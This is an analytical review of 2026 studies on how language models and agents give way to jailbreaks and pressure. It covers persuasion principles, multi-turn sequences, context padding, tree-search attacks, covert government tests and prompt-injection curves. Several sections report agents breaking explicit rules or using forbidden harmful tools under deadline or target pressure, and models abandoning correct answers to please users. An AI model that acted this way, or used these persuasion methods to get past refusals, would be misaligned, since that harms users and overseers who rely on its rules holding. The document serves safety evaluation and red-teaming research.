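*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment on persuasion and refusal, covering 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every conversation ended in a request for help making one of six regulated substances. The team wrote a persuasive prompt for each of seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work, and a matched control prompt without the principle.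 Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

A preliminary study by the same group, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), found a much larger effect on GPT-4o mini. Compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0% over 28,000 conversations. Apparently, half of the prompts asked for a restricted substance and half asked the model to insult the user. Its published rates for each persuasion principle are for the insult requests.

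| Principle | 2025 control | 2025 persuasion | 2026 control | 2026 persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

Dropping the insult, which was an easier request, probably does not explain the smaller effect in 2026, though Meincke and colleagues partly attribute it to that. Across the seven principles, persuasion raised average compliance with the insult from 28% to 68%. Given overall rates of 33.3% and 72.0%, compliance with the drug requests must have risen by about as much, from roughly 39% to 76%. The change of models is a likelier explanation, though the team also changed the substances and rewrote the prompts.

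An average over principles hides how much compliance depends on the wording. Scarcity added 72 points in 2025 and 9 in 2026. The 2026 control prompts asked the same models about the same substances, yet their compliance rates ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than the effect of any principle that year. Some controls also contained pressure. The one for social proof, for example, mentioned that university courses commonly discuss the topic.

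In the published example, the control for commitment is the bare request, which had a compliance rate of 47%. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all had lower rates. Each of them beat its own control, so the principle had an effect, but a user who wanted the answer would apparently have done better just to ask. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles.

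The choice of substances also makes the effect look large. The team deliberately picked ones that the models sometimes refused and sometimes explained, and persuasion changes the failure rate most in that middle range. Persuasion roughly doubled the odds of compliance overall, which would raise a 1% failure rate only to about 2%. The study tested each principle at only one strength, so it doesn't show whether a stronger version would have had more effect.

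### Commitment and retreat as sequences

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies, but it isn't directly comparable to the other principles because it adds an exchange that the control lacks. The model grants a small request before the user makes the real one. In the 2025 study, the small request was for a milder insult, and in the 2026 study, it was a question about a related but less sensitive substance. Without commitment, the average effect in the 2026 study falls from 16 points to 12.

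According to Jordan, the Wharton team scripted the model's earlier compliance. The commitment prompt then contains one demonstration of the kind used in many-shot jailbreaking, on nearly the same topic as the target request. Foot-in-the-door attacks extend the sequence to a dozen steps. The 83% compliance rate thus applies to only one setup, and compliance also depends on how many small requests come first and how close they are to the final one.

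Door-in-the-face requests reverse the order, starting with a large request that the model refuses and then retreating to a smaller one. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reacted to this in opposite ways in Jordan's experiment, and other models were also split. The retreat raised compliance by 14 to 37 points in four of Anthropic's models, lowered it by 16 to 23 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made no clear difference in the other two. No single ranking of techniques would therefore hold for all of these models.

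A further control separates the technique's two parts, the model's refusal and the user's concession. Jordan replaced the refused large request with an equally large one on an unrelated topic, so the model had still just refused a request, but the user had not retreated from it to a smaller one. The refusal alone raised compliance by 17 points in Claude Opus 5 and lowered it by 31 in Haiku 4.5. Retreating from a related request produced more compliance than this control in all nine models, by 1 to 23 points. The concession itself seems to increase compliance in every model, and models differ mainly in how a recent refusal affects what they do next.

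What the user asks for can matter more than either part. Jordan took 265 requests that models sometimes refused, all for usable material, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them on all four tries.

### Tactics that don't form a scale

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five persuasion tactics and found no reliable order of strength among them. Simulated patients pressed 19 models acting as emergency doctors for treatment that medical guidelines advise against. Each of the 1,425 conversations ran for ten exchanges and used one tactic. The patients got their way in 35.1% of conversations when they treated the matter as already decided and in 39.3% when they cited supposed research. The rates for fear, anecdotes and direct challenges fell in between, and none of the ten pairwise differences was significant.

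The tactics may still differ in strength. With 285 conversations per tactic, a real difference of several percentage points could easily go undetected. Ten of the 19 models gave in less than 10% of the time or at least 88% of the time, which left little room for the choice of tactic to change the result. Every patient also kept escalating for ten exchanges whatever the tactic, and the effect of that persistence may have hidden differences between tactics. The models differed far more than the tactics did, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 giving in 0% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.1 100%. GPT-5 never gave in to requests for opioids or antibiotics but ordered an unnecessary brain scan in 52% of the conversations about headaches.

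Larger differences between kinds of pressure appeared in *Talked Out of the Truth*, but their order changed with the timing. The user either put the pressure in the same message as the question or applied it after the model had answered. These are the average rates at which five models switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one:

| Pressure | With the question | After the model's answer |
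|---|---|---|
| Flat statement of the wrong answer | 58% | 52% |
| Claimed authority | 45% | 35% |
| Social consensus | 40% | 41% |
| Stated belief | 30% | 33% |
| Strong conviction | 24% | 24% |

Claimed authority was more persuasive than social consensus when it accompanied the question, but less persuasive when it came afterward. The user pushes only once in the later setting, which the paper describes as repeated pressure, so the reversal reflects when the pressure came rather than how often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.2 account for most of the change, while authority remained slightly more persuasive in both settings for GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

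Of the conditions tested, stating a belief and expressing strong conviction are the closest to a weaker and a stronger version of the same appeal, and expressing conviction was no more effective. When the researchers reworded the prompts, simply stating the belief was still more effective, but the difference was no longer reliable. A bare assertion seems to be at least as effective as a more elaborate one.

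*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. The user pushed a fixed answer three times, with the same wording in all 13 conditions. One condition used only this wording, and the other twelve added a logical fallacy, an emotional appeal or, in one case, two fallacies before it. The extra persuasion slightly reduced yielding. Models ended up endorsing the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals. Emotional appeals had seemed to work best in SPINE, but there the simulated user chose when to use them.

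As in the three-tier conversations of Basta and colleagues, the first push had most of the effect. In 84% of the conversations that ended with the model endorsing the user's answer, the model had first endorsed it right after the first push, although later pushes were more direct.

Yang and colleagues found a much steeper curve when they varied how hard the user's claim was to check. They used logic puzzles and measured that difficulty by the smallest number of clues needed to refute the user's wrong answer. Across eight models with reasoning switched off, the rate of yielding rose from 6% when one clue was enough to 48% when it took 12 or 16. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate rose from 5% at 4 clues to 63% at 8, which corresponds to a slope h of about 5. Claude Sonnet 5's rate stayed near zero through 8 clues and reached 30% at 12.

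Each of the higher levels had only three puzzles, so one unusually hard puzzle could account for much of a jump. The general pattern still makes sense, because on these harder puzzles models yielded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve and in 3.5% of those about puzzles they could. With reasoning at its maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all of the harder puzzles and never yielded. Much of the apparent weakness under pressure therefore came from models deferring to a confident user when they had no reliable answer of their own.

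### Raising the stakes for agents in steps

Models that act through software tools can come under pressure even when no one argues with them. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists tight budgets, deadlines and unreliable tools among the causes. Such pressure is easier to measure than rhetoric, because deadlines and targets have specific values.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one that the instructions explicitly forbade as harmful. The safe tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to twelve increasingly intense messages about problems such as running out of time, money or resources. The test ended when the agent used the harmful tool or the messages ran out. Every model highlighted in the results used the harmful tool more often as the pressure increased, but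 at different rates. Of these models, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest overall score for harmful tool use and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79%.

A rising curve is hard to interpret here because several things increase together. Later messages are more urgent and come from more senior people, and by then the agent has had more failures with the safe tool. The results are also cumulative, so a constant 12% chance of giving in at each level would produce a total of 78% by the twelfth, even if stronger messages had no effect. Starting some agents directly at a high level would separate the effect of stronger messages from that of accumulation. Features unrelated to pressure also mattered a great deal. When the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's score rose from 16% to 59%, although the warnings about the tool stayed the same.

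*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) separates the effect of stronger pressure from the effect of time. Its agents made decisions over 30 periods, and a performance target became more demanding after periods 10 and 20. In matched control runs, the target never changed. One task was to manage investments without exceeding a limit on risky holdings, and another was to set wages without going below the legal minimum. The table gives the share of actions that broke the task's rule.

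| Model | Investments, periods 11–20 | Investments, periods 21–30 | Wages, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 97% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 93% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 67% |

No model broke either rule in the first ten periods or in the control runs, and none paid an illegal wage before period 21. After the first ten periods, seven of the eight models went from fully complying with the investment rule to breaking it at least 90% of the time. This is the most abrupt change in any of these experiments, but the design largely explains it, as Ling and colleagues note. The first increase raised the investment target beyond what an agent could achieve legally, so every later investment decision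 involved the same conflict between meeting the target and following the rule.

Once the target conflicted with the rule, increasing the conflict had little further effect. The average violation rate was 87.5% before the second increase in the investment target and 84% after it, and Qwen3-Max broke the rule less often. In the wage task, a target only 5% below the legal minimum was enough to make five models break the rule. To find out whether the models themselves have a threshold, researchers would need to vary the target in small steps on either side of the legal limit.

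Models can also follow a clear rule under pressure that easily changes their answers. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had models act as support agents who could change a customer's email address only after the system confirmed the customer's identity. The user pressed for the change with appeals that mostly grew stronger over the conversation. Five of the seven models never made an unauthorized change in 960 conversations each, including Llama, which had given up almost every correct answer in the first experiment. Ministral 3 3B was the main exception. It gave in to 36% of the users who claimed authority and at most 5% of those who used any other kind of pressure. All the scenarios came from one template, so models might not follow other rules as well.

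An open demand to break a rule may be easier to resist than a target that conflicts with the rule. In separate one-off tests of the investment limit, Ling and colleagues found that all eight models refused every time the user asked them to exceed it. When the models had only a return target to meet, without being asked to exceed the limit, two did so more than 90% of the time.

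## Longer context without added persuasion

Demonstrations, conversation turns and repeated arguments all lengthen the context, so some of their effect might come from length alone. If so, a model could become less safe while reading a long report or working through a large code base, even when nobody is trying to persuade it.

### Changing only the length

To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter keeps the harmful request the same and varies the amount of padding around it. The padding should be neutral, with no arguments, instructions or examples of bad behavior. Text from novels is close to neutral. Articles on the topic of the request are less suitable because they might make it look more suspicious or more ordinary. Random tokens carry no message, but they don't resemble normal input. Even harmless questions with answers aren't neutral, because they show an assistant that always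 answers.

The position of the padding matters too. Padding can separate the request from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) if it comes before the request, or from the model's answer if it comes after. It may also separate the parts of a multi-part request. Experimenters therefore need to vary where the padding goes as well as its length. They also need to pad harmless tasks in the same way, to check that the model can still do them.

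### Agents that lose track of the task

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, used most of these controls on AI agents. They took harmful tasks and harmless counterparts from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated software tools, and chose the version with step-by-step instructions so that poor planning would not limit the results. They padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of fiction, related articles, other task descriptions or random tokens. These are the results for random tokens placed after the task:

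| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

The paper gives two figures for Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens, about 10% in the summary and about half the original rate in the results. By either figure, Grok refused less often as the context grew, while GPT-4.1 nano refused more often. Grok's performance also collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, although its context window holds 2 million, but this was a failure of competence rather than safety. Both models performed better when the padding came before the task, perhaps because the instructions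 were then closer to where the agent started work.

A model's refusal rate can rise without the model becoming more cautious. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. An agent that has lost track of its task may say it can't help, and a judge may label that a refusal. GPT-4.1 nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its performance kept getting worse.

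Questions with false premises produce a similar pattern. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate rose to 78.8% by 512,000 tokens. The models corrected fewer false premises as context grew because they answered fewer questions. They did not agree with more of the premises, since sycophancy and fabrication rates stayed flat.

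Lower capability can also hide lower safety. If r is the share of harmful tasks an agent refuses and c is how much of a task it completes when it doesn't refuse, the average harm score is roughly

H = (1 − r) × c

Suppose padding the context lowers the refusal rate r from 50% to 20%, and lowers the completion rate on attempted tasks c from 80% to 25%. The share of harmful tasks completed, H, falls from 40% to 20%, so the agent looks twice as safe even though it now attempts 80% of the harmful tasks instead of 50%.

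For GPT-4.1 nano, the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, and its performance on harmless tasks halved. Together, these changes would reduce its harm score to about 32% of the original, and the measured score fell to about a third. This estimate is rough because an agent that refuses partway through a task still gets credit for the steps it has completed. But the agent's declining competence seems to explain at least as much of the fall in harm as its more frequent refusals do.

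Those partway refusals are a problem because the agent may already have gathered information or taken other harmful steps. They made up a larger share of refusals in longer contexts, especially for Grok. Grok's falling refusal rate caused little harm in this test because the agent could hardly do anything at 200,000 tokens, but a more capable successor with the same refusal rate would be much more dangerous.

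### Stated and inferred requests

A model also has to recognize that a request is harmful, which is harder when the request isn't stated outright. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench dataset. They inserted each request at random points in the text of books, with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. In one condition, a single passage contained the full request. In the other three, they split it into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole aim, so the model had to combine them. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question.

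A judging model marked an answer as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request. The safety ratio is the share of answers not marked unsafe. In the table, the figures for inferred requests are averages over the three fragmented conditions.

| Models and requests | No padding | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 models, stated | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| All 15 models, inferred | 56% | 43% | 42% |
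| GPT-OSS-120B, inferred | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, inferred | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, inferred | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, inferred | 44% | 64% | 60% |

Without padding, the average safety ratio was 44 points lower when the model had to infer the request than when the request was stated. Adding 64,000 tokens of padding lowered the ratio by another 14 points for inferred requests and 5 points for stated ones. Inference therefore had a much larger effect than length, and most of the effect of length had appeared by 16,000 tokens.

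Fu and colleagues conclude that longer contexts widen the gap in failure rates between stated and inferred requests. The gap did widen in percentage points, but the relative increase was larger for stated requests, whose failure rate rose from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 18, than for inferred requests, whose rate rose from 44% to 58%. Gemini 3 Flash accounted for more than half of the failures on stated requests at 64,000 tokens, carrying out 45 of the 100 stated requests. Six of the 15 models carried out none.

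The safety ratio also counts an answer as safe if the model missed the request. When GPT-OSS-20B had to find a harmless request stated in the text, its accuracy fell from 95% without padding to 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its 99% safety ratio for stated harmful requests at that length may therefore be partly due to missed requests. Missed requests can't explain why the ratio fell for inferred requests, because they would raise it. The model also reconstructed at least 95% of the harmless fragmented requests at every length.

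In the main experiment, longer padding also put more distance between the fragments. A smaller experiment separated the two effects by keeping the fragments side by side in some prompts and scattering them in others. Between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B's safety ratio fell from 92% to 79% with adjacent fragments and from 77% to 58% with scattered ones. Length therefore lowered the ratio even when the fragments were adjacent, and scattering them lowered it by another 15 to 21 points. For GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio fell by about 9 points in both layouts, and scattering made little difference.

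Long contexts also seem to do less damage when the model reasons more about the request before answering, at least for GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B's safety ratio for inferred requests fell from 72% without padding to 12% at 64,000 tokens. At high effort, it fell from 92% to 63%. At 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B failed to recognize the harmful aim in its reasoning in 73% of cases at low effort and 13% at high effort.

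### Length compared with content

Kim and colleagues' best evidence that length matters more than the number of demonstrations comes from harmful demonstrations of different lengths. Length clearly mattered more for Qwen2.5 7B. With 128 demonstrations, the model failed on 2% of requests when the demonstrations filled about 8,000 tokens, 4% at about 32,000 and 92% at about 128,000.

The result does not hold for every model. Llama 3.1 70B also failed on at least 80% of requests at the maximum length, whether the context held 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations, but the other four models in the same comparison never failed on more than 14% at that length.

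Kim and colleagues then filled the context with other material. These are the failure rates at about 128,000 tokens for the two models that were most affected by length:

| Content | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 87% | 85% |
| Ordinary questions and answers | 71% | 33% |
| Essays | 68% | 15% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10% | 76% |
| Meaningless continuous text | 18% | 95% |

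The table supports their claim that an attack doesn't need harmful examples to work, but not the stronger claim that content hardly matters, since failure rates at the same length ranged from 10% to 95%. Of the material tested, meaningless text affected Llama most but had little effect on Qwen.

These five conditions show how padding changes the strength of an existing attack. They do not isolate the effect of length, because every prompt began by telling the model to ignore its safety rules. Kim and colleagues also tried a harmless instruction, but only with harmful demonstrations, never with neutral padding.

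For Llama 3.1 70B, the attack became much stronger and then weaker as the essays got longer. The failure rate was 3% at 512 tokens, 21% at about 2,000, 91% at 8,000, 47% at 32,000 and 15% at 128,000. One possible explanation is that a moderate amount of text weakens the effect of safety training, while a large amount also weakens the effect of the malicious instruction at the start. The experiment can't test this, because adding text always increased the distance between the instruction and the request.

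### Curves that change direction

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) placed passages from a 1908 book about horses before a fixed attack on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. The attack succeeded 55% of the time without this padding, 48% with about 8,000 tokens of it, 49% with 16,000, 54% with 33,000 and 64% with 66,000. The padding seems to have protected the model when it was short but weakened it when it was long. Lowet and Kurzeja left three other attacks out of this test because padding strongly affected their success even when the model had no added defense.

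Padding also weakened the effect of a system prompt that told the model to be safe. With enough text between this prompt and the attack, the model did worse than with the same padding and no safety prompt. Lowet and Kurzeja attribute this to the model paying less attention to distant instructions. But in Fu and colleagues' experiments, a system prompt that asked the model to consider whether the combined information was harmful still worked well in long contexts. In one 64,000-token condition, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's safety ratio from 40% to 95%. System prompts therefore don't always lose their effect with distance, though the two experiments used different models, prompts and attacks.

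There is less evidence on current frontier models. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 three-phase security tasks. The agent either started each phase with a fresh context or carried over everything from the earlier phases. With the carried-over context, it correctly refused 3.9 percentage points less often, and its rate of correct compliance did not change. The carried-over text contained the agent's own earlier work, so it was not neutral, much as a long conversation contains the model's earlier replies. The small difference is therefore reassuring, but *CyberDualEval* calls for more runs, tasks and models.

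The effect of context length on safety is irregular. On average, the 15 models that Fu and colleagues tested became less safe as the context grew, but the decline nearly stopped after 16,000 tokens. Between no padding and 64,000 tokens, the safety ratio for inferred requests fell in 12 models and rose in three. GPT-5.2's ratio fell and then partly recovered. Three lengths are too few to show whether any of these changes was abrupt. In the other experiments, the sharpest changes came near a model's maximum context length or, for Grok, at the length where it could no longer do its tasks. There is no sign of a threshold common to all models.

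A curve that changes direction may also have no single median effective dose. With essays as padding, Llama 3.1 70B's failure rate rose above 50% between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and fell back below it between 16,000 and 32,000. A tester who tried only 2,000 and 64,000 tokens would have measured failure rates of 21% and 17% and missed the peak of 91% between them.

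## Tests and incidents on deployed systems

In laboratory tests, experimenters control how much adversarial pressure a model faces and record its refusals as well as its failures. When people attack a deployed product, they decide how much pressure to apply, and usually only the provider can see the unsuccessful attacks. The product also has defenses outside the model, including filters that screen requests and answers, and account monitoring that can lead the provider to suspend a user.

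### How deployment changes the curve

A filter can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, or it can limit the share of requests that ever succeed. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts and a filter blocks 95% of those answers at random. The attacker then needs about 20 times as many attempts, but the curve of cumulative failure rate against attempts keeps its shape on a logarithmic axis. If the filter instead always blocks the same 95% of requests and never blocks the rest, the cumulative failure rate levels off at 5%.

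Account monitoring limits how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and there is no monitoring, 63% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts. If each failed attempt also carries a 10% risk of suspension, only about 9% succeed before they lose the account. If each attacker can open ten accounts, the share rises to 62%.

Some products also switch between models, so a test of such a product measures both models and the rule for choosing between them. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's Fable 5 sent roughly 8% of ordinary benchmark tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

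Missing records of failed attempts also make attacks look easier than they are. Suppose many users each make up to ten attempts, again with a 1% chance of success per attempt. About 10% of them succeed, after 5.4 attempts on average. Anyone who hears only about the successes will think that five or six attempts are usually enough, although about 90% of the users failed all ten times.

Most public reports of misuse omit the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them. This is true of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which consists of case studies, and of OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database. The OECD entry records that OpenAI suspended accounts that had sought such instructions. Providers could calculate a failure rate from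 their own logs by counting the attempts on each account before the first harmful answer and treating accounts whose users gave up as censored observations.

They would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its objection is fair and applies to several of the tests below.

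### Successes by refinement step

The most detailed of these tests is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco attacked Anthropic models through a hosted service that passes requests to them. The original June 2026 study covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. The test set contained 7,826 harmful requests. An open model without safety training wrote the attacks, and an answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judging models rated it harmful.

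| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, guided by the target's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting, guided by the target's replies | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | not run |
| One persuasive message | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers | 0.2% | under 0.1% | not run |

In the tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the most promising ones and builds on them, for up to three steps. The first step produced 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1.

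These counts imply that the hazard fell after the first step, from 3.2% to an average of about 1.5% per step over the next two for Fable 5, and from 4.7% to about 2.1% for Fable 5.1. This decline could occur just because the requests easiest to break failed first, so it doesn't show that the models became more resistant as the attack went on.

Franco concludes that extra steps gain the attacker little. That seems too strong, since going from one step to three raised the share of requests that succeeded against Fable 5 from 3.2% to 6.1%. A test that stopped after the first step would have missed nearly half of those successes. Three steps are also too few to show where the success rate levels off. In the Best-of-N experiments, the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still rising after thousands of attempts.

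The step counts for Fable 5 add up to 477, but the judges confirmed only 393 successes for that attack, and the study doesn't explain the difference. If the other 84 were false alarms, the true share of successes at the first step could be between 41% and 63%. For Fable 5.1 the two totals, 670 and 685, are much closer.

Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from not answering. Across the tree-search and persuasion attacks, it returned some text on 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among tree-search attempts that got a reply, the attack succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Franco infers that tree search breaks Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 about equally often when they reply. But Fable 5 probably returned nothing on the more obviously harmful prompts, so the comparison is between its replies to milder prompts and Opus 4.8's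 replies to nearly all of them.

An empty reply could come from the model or from a filter in front of it. The study was not designed to test the filters in Anthropic's own products, but Fable 5 failed on only 0.3% of cybersecurity attempts, compared with 9.2% for Opus 4.8. Another evaluator, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. A filter on those subjects may explain both results.

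Among replies to one persuasive message, Fable 5.1 failed 9.5% of the time and Fable 5 only 0.7%, so missing replies can't explain the gap. The newer model seems easier to persuade, but Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and did not rerun it on Fable 5, so better-written messages may explain some of the increase.

### Five turns and an 88% headline

In July 2026, news outlets reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering each conversation around the model's restrictions. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to the *Wall Street Journal*.

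"Within five turns" means that the successful conversations needed at most five turns. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of conversations that failed, and most attempts could have failed even though the successes were quick.

The headline also mentions success rates of up to 88%, which appears to come from a different Cisco study, published in May. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) report a multi-turn success rate of 88.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning switched off. Grok is not one of the three chatbots in the July reports, and the rate covers many kinds of harmful request.

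The May study tested 15 commercial models without the filters a finished product would have. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 466 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns.

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
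| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The two columns must differ in the kind of attack as well as its length, so the rows don't isolate the effect of adding turns. If the longer attacks had begun with the same single prompts, extra turns could only have added successes, but the rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell by 26 points. A difference in the kind of attack could also help explain GPT-5.4's ninefold increase, which Conley and Chang attribute to pressure over several turns.

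The published results don't break down success by turn, so the hazard (the chance of success at a given turn if no earlier turn succeeded) is unknown. The reported rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. The share of conversations with at least one success would usually be higher, and it is probably closer to what readers take "multi-turn success rate" to mean.

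The two Grok rows make a cleaner comparison because the tests differed only in whether reasoning was on. Turning it on halved the multi-turn rate. A curve for "Grok 4.1 Fast" would therefore be ambiguous unless the tester named the reasoning setting, which a user of someone else's product may have no way of knowing.

### Covert tests by the US government

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November, all four produced feasible information for planning an attack, two for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

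Unlike most laboratory tests, this one included the defenses around the model. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. One provider locked the account only after its chatbot had handed over the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). A suspension that late can stop further requests but doesn't prevent the first disclosure.

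ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators assigned each platform to a scenario at random and tested it once. They succeeded on all four platforms, which makes it hard to believe that such failures are extremely rare on these products. For any single platform, though, one success in one test is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%.

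The amount of adversarial pressure is equally vague. "Less than 12 hours" could mean 20 minutes or 11 hours, and an experienced tester applies more pressure in an hour than a beginner does. GAO acknowledges that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The results therefore show that each platform's resistance failed in less than 12 hours against one investigating team, but not whether it weakened gradually or failed all at once.

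Raw Story reports that the companies objected to the test because it had no control group to show whether a search engine would have provided the same material. GAO agrees that the information wasn't new but says the danger is how quickly the platforms combined it into a workable plan. Some of this material might not count as a failure by the standard Anthropic applied to the claimed Fable 5 jailbreak. A control group with only a search engine and the same 12 hours would have shown how much the chatbots added, but it would not have changed the finding that the safeguards were triggered and didn't stop the investigators.

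CyberScoop reported that British and American government researchers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, after Anthropic gave them access to its models and some of its safeguard systems. Outside attackers lack this access, so they would probably need more effort to find one.

Hours of expert work are still a sensible unit for this kind of attack, because experts think between attempts and may take a day to prepare a single one. A tester would need several teams working separately on the same system to draw a curve, with a record of when each first succeeded and a time limit after which teams that have not succeeded count as censored. One team's time gives only one point, and much of the variation may be between teams.

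### Published curves for repeated attempts

Developers' system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, come closer to a full curve. The relevant tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The agent fails if it obeys the attacker. This differs from giving the user a harmful answer, but testers can count attempts in the same way.

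VentureBeat compared four developers' documents from spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The figures for the two newer models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

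| Model and test | Attempts | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

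Opus 4.5 is the only model in the table with three data points. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rate is close to that prediction at 10 attempts but far below it at 100. The measured rates rise gradually, as a mixture of easy and hard cases would produce, and show no sign of a threshold.

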